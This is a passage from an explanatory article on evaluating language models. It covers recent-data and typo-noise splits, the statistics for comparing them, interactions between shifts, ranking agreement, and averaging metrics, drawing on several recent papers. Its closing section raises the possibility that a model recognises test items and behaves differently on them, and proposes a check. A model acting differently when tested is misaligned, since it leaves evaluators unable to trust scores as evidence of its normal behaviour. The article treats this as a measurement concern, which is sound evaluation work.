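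Pairing helps here because 460 items had the same result in both versions, so their difficulty, whether high or low, cancels out of the comparison. The benefit is smaller when more answers change. If 70 answers had turned wrong and 50 had turned right, the drop would still be 4 points, but the standard error would be 2.2 points. A report on a noisy split should therefore give the number of answers that turned wrong and the number that turned right, as well as the two scores.

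Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. If the 500 questions came from 50 templates, a model would tend to get all the questions from one template right or all of them wrong, and the true errors would be larger than the formulas give.

### A reference model for the recent split

The interval from 3 to 13 points covers only sampling error. To find out whether the recent items are harder, the tester can give both splits to a reference model whose training data extends past both periods. Suppose it scores 83% on the same-source items and 77% on the recent ones. Neither period is new to this model, yet it also loses 6 points. If the recent items are 6 points harder for both models, the loss that remains for the tested model is

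(84 − 76) − (83 − 77) = 2 points

Thomas and colleagues' excess loss applies the same idea to predicting text, except that they trained the reference models themselves.

The remaining 2 points are very uncertain. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the items in each split. The paired formula then gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the gap between the models on each split, and 2.0 points for the change in that gap between splits. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −2 to 6 points. Even with 2,000 items in each split, the standard error of the change would be 1.0 point, and a true effect of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from zero.

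The comparison also depends on three assumptions about the reference model:

- **Equal familiarity with both periods.** Its training data may contain less about the later period, especially if that period ended shortly before its cutoff. In that case some of its 6-point loss is due to missing knowledge, and the comparison overestimates the difficulty of the recent items.
- **Equal leakage in both periods.** If the recent questions leaked into its training data more than the older ones did, its recent score is too high and the comparison underestimates their difficulty. The tested model's same-source score can also contain leaked answers, which would remain in the final 2 points.
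- **The same response to difficulty.** A harder set of questions may cost a weak model 10 points and a model that answers almost everything correctly only 2. The reference model should therefore have a similar same-source score to the tested model, as it does here.

When a recent split is first released, there may be no model trained on later data. The tester can publish the raw gap and add the comparison once such a model exists, or use an old model whose training cutoff precedes both periods. Both splits are new to that model, so a difference between its scores is mostly due to difficulty, although the later period is further from its training data.

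### Datasets that combine several tests

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan came close to the three-way design in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026). They fine-tuned models to predict which of two research ideas had done better on a given benchmark. The same-source test has 869 pairs of ideas from language-processing leaderboards. A second test has 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, with results published in 2024 or later. For a third test, another language model reworded the winning idea in each same-source pair. A prediction counts as correct only if the model picks the right idea when the pair is shown in either order, so random guessing would score 25%.

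Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to give only the answer, scored 77.1% on the same-source test and 45.7% on the later pairs from other fields, a gap of 31 points. GPT-5, which had no training on this task, also fell, from 61.1% to 46.0%. If GPT-5's drop reflects how much harder the second test is, difficulty may account for about 15 of the 31 points. The researchers left pairs with close results out of the first test but kept them in the second, which supports this explanation.

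The research field changed along with the date, so the remaining 16 points are not a measure of ageing. Qwen3-8B came out in 2025, so its pretraining data may have included some of the later papers. Rewording made little difference to the trained models, which suggests they did not depend heavily on exact phrasing.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the test on later papers covers the same broad fields as the same-source test. A model reads the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period, and predicts which has more citations. The training pairs come from papers published up to the end of 2024. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 pairs from the same collection and 904 pairs from 2025, again requiring a model to make the same choice whichever paper came first. The table gives percentage accuracy for four of their eight models.

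| Model | Same-source, before training | Same-source, after | 2025 papers, before training | 2025 papers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1 | 77.3 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7 | 82.7 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.2 | 79.9 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5 | 81.5 | 59.3 | 73.9 |

What Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-4B learned in training carried over to new papers about equally well. Training helped both models less on the 2025 papers than on the same-source ones, by 3.4 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 3.0 for Qwen3-4B. The scores after training, taken alone, would make Qwen3-4B seem far better at generalising, because it scored 3.6 points higher on the 2025 papers than on the same-source ones, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 7.6 points lower. But most of that difference existed before training, when Qwen3-4B was already 6.6 points higher on the 2025 papers and Qwen2.5-32B was 4.2 points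 lower.

The difference in starting scores may come from pretraining. The Qwen3 versions date from July 2025 and the Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so only the Qwen3 models' pretraining data could have included text about some of the 2025 papers or their topics. Tong and colleagues report that training still improved accuracy on papers published after each base model's release, so earlier exposure to those papers cannot explain the improvements.

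Scores from before training matter just as much for the test on other fields. When the researchers trained Qwen3-30B only on computer science papers, its score rose by 9.3 points in computer science, to 82.7%, but by only 3.4 points in mathematics, from 79.9% to 83.3%. The final scores alone would suggest that the training transferred perfectly to mathematics.

A test that defines the right answer differently can also be easier. The Qwen3-30B model trained on citations from all fields scored 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions had the better review scores, compared with 82.7% for citations. Before training, the model also scored higher on reviews (76.8%) than on citations (69.7%).

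In *LLM4Impact*, Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026) predicted the number of citations itself. They trained their system on 800,000 papers from 2005 to 2017 and tested it on 400,000 others from those years and 500,000 "fresh" ones from 2018 to 2020. The error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose from 0.710 to 0.786. Roughly speaking, a typical prediction was off by a factor of 2.0 on the earlier papers and 2.2 on the fresh ones.

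With so many papers, sampling error is negligible, but the earlier and newer papers may still differ in difficulty. The error of NAIP, the strongest competing system, also rose, from 0.790 to 0.844. LLM4Impact's lead over NAIP shrank from 10.1% to 6.9%, so comparing them only on the earlier papers would have overstated LLM4Impact's advantage on new ones.

The "fresh" papers are new only to the part of the system that the researchers trained. The system also contains Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from 2024. Cao and colleagues argue that language models had not memorised the citation counts, because models not trained on the task made the largest errors.

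They also found a technical cause of errors on later papers. A system that learns a separate set of numbers for each publication year has no trained numbers for 2018 if its training data ends in 2017. They replaced these sets with a continuous function of the date, which gives usable values for later years. A gap in scores between periods can therefore come from how a system represents dates, even if language and facts have hardly changed.

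### Changing one factor at a time

A simulator lets researchers change one factor while keeping the others fixed. In *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), models diagnose faults in a simulated motor-driven hinge of the kind that unfolds solar panels. The language models read the sensor measurements as a table of text. One test split has the same distribution as the training data. In each of three others, the researchers changed only one factor: the temperature, the population of hinges or the amount of sensor noise.

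The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the possible diagnoses, for three versions of Qwen2.5-3B. The first was trained on 8,000 records labelled with the correct diagnoses. The other two were trained on fewer labelled records, plus explanations written by a larger model.

| Training | Same distribution | Temperature | Different hinges | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses only | 0.868 | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.752 |
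| With explanations from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.701 | 0.678 |
| With explanations from Qwen2.5-72B | 0.767 | 0.772 | 0.712 | 0.641 |

The model trained only on diagnoses lost about 3 points when the temperature changed, 12 with more sensor noise and 16 with different hinges. A single test that changed all three factors would have produced one large gap without showing that the hinges mattered most. The separate scores also show that this model's 9-to-10-point lead disappeared with different hinges. The researchers trained each of the other two models only once, so the tiny differences on that split mean little.

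The best type of model also changed between test sets. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, scored highest on the same-distribution split (0.904) and on different hinges. With more sensor noise, the language model trained on diagnoses matched two neural networks that read the raw signals, and all three did better than XGBoost.

The shifted splits contain new records rather than altered copies of the same-distribution ones, so the tester has to use the unpaired formula even for sensor noise. A simulator could allow a paired comparison by generating each record twice, once with ordinary noise and once with more.

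Some datasets include altered samples but do not separate them from the rest. *xVerify* (2025) describes a model that checks whether other models' answers are correct. One test set has 5,194 samples from the same pool as the training data, and a second has 5,366 samples from seven benchmarks absent from that pool. The designers also altered existing samples to make them more challenging, and added the results to the training set and both test sets. The difference between the two test scores can indicate the effect of new sources, but measuring the effect of the alterations would require scoring the altered samples separately.

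### Do the effects of time and noise add up?

Real users ask about recent events and make typing mistakes in the same message. If the effects simply add up, the model in the worked example should score 84 − 8 − 4 = 72% on noisy versions of the recent items. To check, the designer needs a fourth set of results:

| Items | Clean (%) | Noisy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source | 84 | 80 | 4 |
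| Recent | 76 | 66 | 10 |

In this invented case, noise lowers the score by 6 points more on recent items than on same-source ones, a difference statisticians call an interaction. It could arise if the recent questions contain unfamiliar names, since a model may be unable to recognise a misspelled name it has never seen spelled correctly. Suppose noise changed 62 of the recent answers from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The drop of 10 points then has a standard error of about 1.7, and the interaction of 6 points has one of about 2.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

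The size of an interaction also depends on whether the effect of noise is measured in percentage points or as a proportional change in the error rate. On same-source items, noise raised the error rate from 16% to 20%, an increase of a quarter. The same proportional increase on recent items would raise the error rate from 24% to 30%, giving a score of 70%. Measured this way, the model's score is 4 points lower than expected instead of 6.

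The largest experiment on combined shifts concerns images. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained or tested over 100,000 models on eight datasets. One dataset consists of coloured shapes, and the task is to name the shape. The researchers could choose the training images to create any of three shifts:

- **Spurious correlation:** Almost all squares in the training images are red, almost all ellipses yellow and almost all hearts blue. In the test images, colour and shape are unrelated.
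- **Low data drift:** Some colours are rare in training but as common as the others in the test.
- **Unseen data shift:** Some colours in the test do not appear in training at all.

They also combined the shifts, for example by linking shape to object colour and leaving one background colour out of the training images. Accuracy was usually lower with several shifts than with one. But spurious correlation alone lowered accuracy more than the other two shifts combined, and adding other shifts to it lowered accuracy very little further.

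One likely reason is that a second shift cannot lower the score on an item the model already gets wrong because of the first. If a model calls every red object a square, its answer for a red heart is already wrong, and a new background cannot make it worse. A similar limit may apply to language models that score close to random guessing, and may explain why Llama-3-8B lost less than expected on MMLU when typos and non-native features were combined.

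These image results are weak evidence about how recent content and typos combine, because none of the three shifts resembles a typo. They do show that designers should measure combined effects directly. If a benchmark already has a recent split, designers only need to add a noisy copy of each recent item.

### Do the splits rank models alike?

If every split ranked models in the same order, one score would be enough to choose between them, even if the scores themselves differed widely from split to split. This is nearly true for image classifiers tested on new samples from the same source. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers made new test sets by repeating the procedures behind two famous image benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new sets, but a model's score on the original set predicted its score on the new one well.

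An older study of language tasks, *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023), found much less agreement. The researchers trained six systems, including BART and T5, and ranked them on 18 splits of four datasets. Most of the splits tested compositional generalisation (handling new combinations of familiar parts). They measured agreement between two splits with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the systems rank in the same order on both and −1 if the order is reversed. If there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of system pairs that rank in the same order on both splits.

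The average τ was 0.22, so two splits gave the same order for about 61% of pairs on average, compared with 50% by chance. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits had a τ above 0.7. Part of the disagreement came from variation between training runs, since τ averaged only 0.76 between repeated runs on the same split.

Results could differ greatly between tests. T5 and BART scored similarly, at 82.9% and 78.6%, when they had to turn new kinds of English sentence into logical formulas, but T5 scored 95.0% and BART 0.4% when they had to carry out commands that used "jump" in new combinations. The other four systems also scored below 1% on the "jump" test, so their order there is practically meaningless. Many of the low values of τ may be due to tests that nearly every system failed.

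Rankings from splits of human-written datasets agreed better with each other, with an average τ of 0.54. Rankings also tended to be more alike between splits of the same dataset than between splits made by the same method on different datasets. This suggests that a recent or noisy split should come from the same source as the reference split, because otherwise a change in ranking may be due to the source. The systems are all much weaker than current language models, so the exact values are mainly of historical interest.

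*Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with more recent models. The two tasks are to find expressions that refer to times, such as "Monday", and expressions that refer to events, such as "announced". The study combines six models with seven prompt styles to make 42 set-ups. The basic test uses sentences from news articles. The others use altered sentences, sentences with replaced vocabulary, whole articles or hospital notes, or combine both tasks.

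For every pair of set-ups, the researchers checked whether a significant advantage on the basic test remained on the other tests. They used a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of test items and compares both set-ups on it. For time expressions, an advantage usually carried over to altered sentences and longer texts, but was much less likely to carry over to hospital notes. For event expressions, the ranking on hospital notes tended to be the reverse of the ranking on the other tests.

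The models missed between two-thirds and four-fifths of the events that annotators had marked in the hospital notes. Medical vocabulary is one possible reason. Another is that these annotators may have counted different things as events, in which case the right answers changed along with the inputs. The 42 set-ups also use only six models, so the experiment provides more evidence about prompts than about differences between models.

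The evidence is mixed on whether models keep their ranking on later data. The seven trained systems that Cao and colleagues compared ranked in the same order on earlier and newer papers, although the gap between the best and worst was about a quarter smaller on the newer ones. In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, however, Qwen3-4B was 4 points behind Qwen2.5-32B, a model eight times as large, on same-source papers but 7 points ahead on papers from 2025. The same-source score would have led someone who needed a model to judge new papers to choose the larger one, which costs more to run and was less accurate on them.

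The ranking of two training methods reversed in the same way in the experiment by Mule and colleagues. On the same-source test, Qwen3-8B trained to give only the answer scored 77.1%, against 71.4% for a version trained to reason first. The reasoning version scored higher on the later pairs from other fields (49.1% against 45.7%) and on 1,750 pairs that another research group had assembled (67.5% against 63.4%).

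### What an average hides

Averaging the splits gives a leaderboard the single number it needs for each model, but the average can hide large differences between models. The model in the worked example scores 84%, 76% and 80%, an average of 80%. A second model that scores 90% on the same-source items, 60% on the recent ones and 90% on the noisy ones has the same average. The second model would be the better choice for sorting badly typed messages about familiar matters, but a poor one for answering questions about current events.

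The average also gives old content more weight than new. The noisy items are copies of the same-source ones, so two-thirds of the average depends on the same 500 questions. If some of their answers leaked, the leak can raise both the same-source and noisy scores. Because the 1,500 results come from only 1,000 different questions, a standard error that treats them as independent will usually be too small.

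In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) examine the same problem within 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They point out that a model with 90% accuracy in microbiology and 50% in plant biology may average 70%, which describes its accuracy in neither subject. In ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions, so many questions are about biology that the overall score can hide weaknesses in physics or geography.

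They propose reporting a second number, called Harmony, which is meant to be high when a model does about equally well on every part of a benchmark. If part i contains a share wᵢ of the items and the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ, the calculation is

Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k

Here μ is the overall accuracy, k is the number of parts, and b sets how quickly a part's weight falls as its accuracy moves away from μ. H is close to 1 when the weights pᵢ are nearly equal, and lower when a few parts have most of the weight.

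Uzunoğlu and colleagues designed Harmony for parts that a program finds, up to 20 in each benchmark. It works badly when there are only a few splits. If microbiology and plant biology have equal numbers of questions, scores of 90% and 50% are equally far from the average. The two weights are then equal and H is 1, the highest possible value, as it would be for two scores of 70%.

With three equal splits, H cannot distinguish small gaps from large ones. The researchers set b in proportion to the typical spread of the scores, so H has the same value, about 0.98, for scores of 84%, 80% and 76% as for scores of 100%, 80% and 60%. For three splits, printing the three scores with the standard errors of the two gaps is simpler and more informative.

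A user who needs a single number can weight the splits by expected use. If 70% of a service's messages are clean questions about familiar matters, 20% are about recent ones and 10% contain typos, the first model's expected score is 0.7 × 84 + 0.2 × 76 + 0.1 × 80 = 82%. The second model's is 84%. If the shares were instead 30%, 60% and 10%, the first model would score 79% and the second 72%. These calculations assume that no message is both about recent matters and misspelled. Estimating performance on such messages requires the fourth set of results.

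### Models that recognise a test

All three splits consist of test items, so none of them controls for the difference between a test and ordinary use. If a model can recognise a test and responds to it differently, its scores may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour even when both gaps are small. Fomin identified a prompt's dataset from a model's activations, which shows that a model can contain the information needed to recognise a familiar benchmark, but not that it uses that information. Recent items do little to prevent recognition because they usually have the same format as older ones. Noise could make an item look more like a real message, or more like a test if the errors are obviously artificial. The noisy gap would include any resulting change in behaviour. A tester could check whether a model behaves differently on tests by comparing its replies to real requests with its replies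 to test items of the same kind and difficulty, using the same marking rules.
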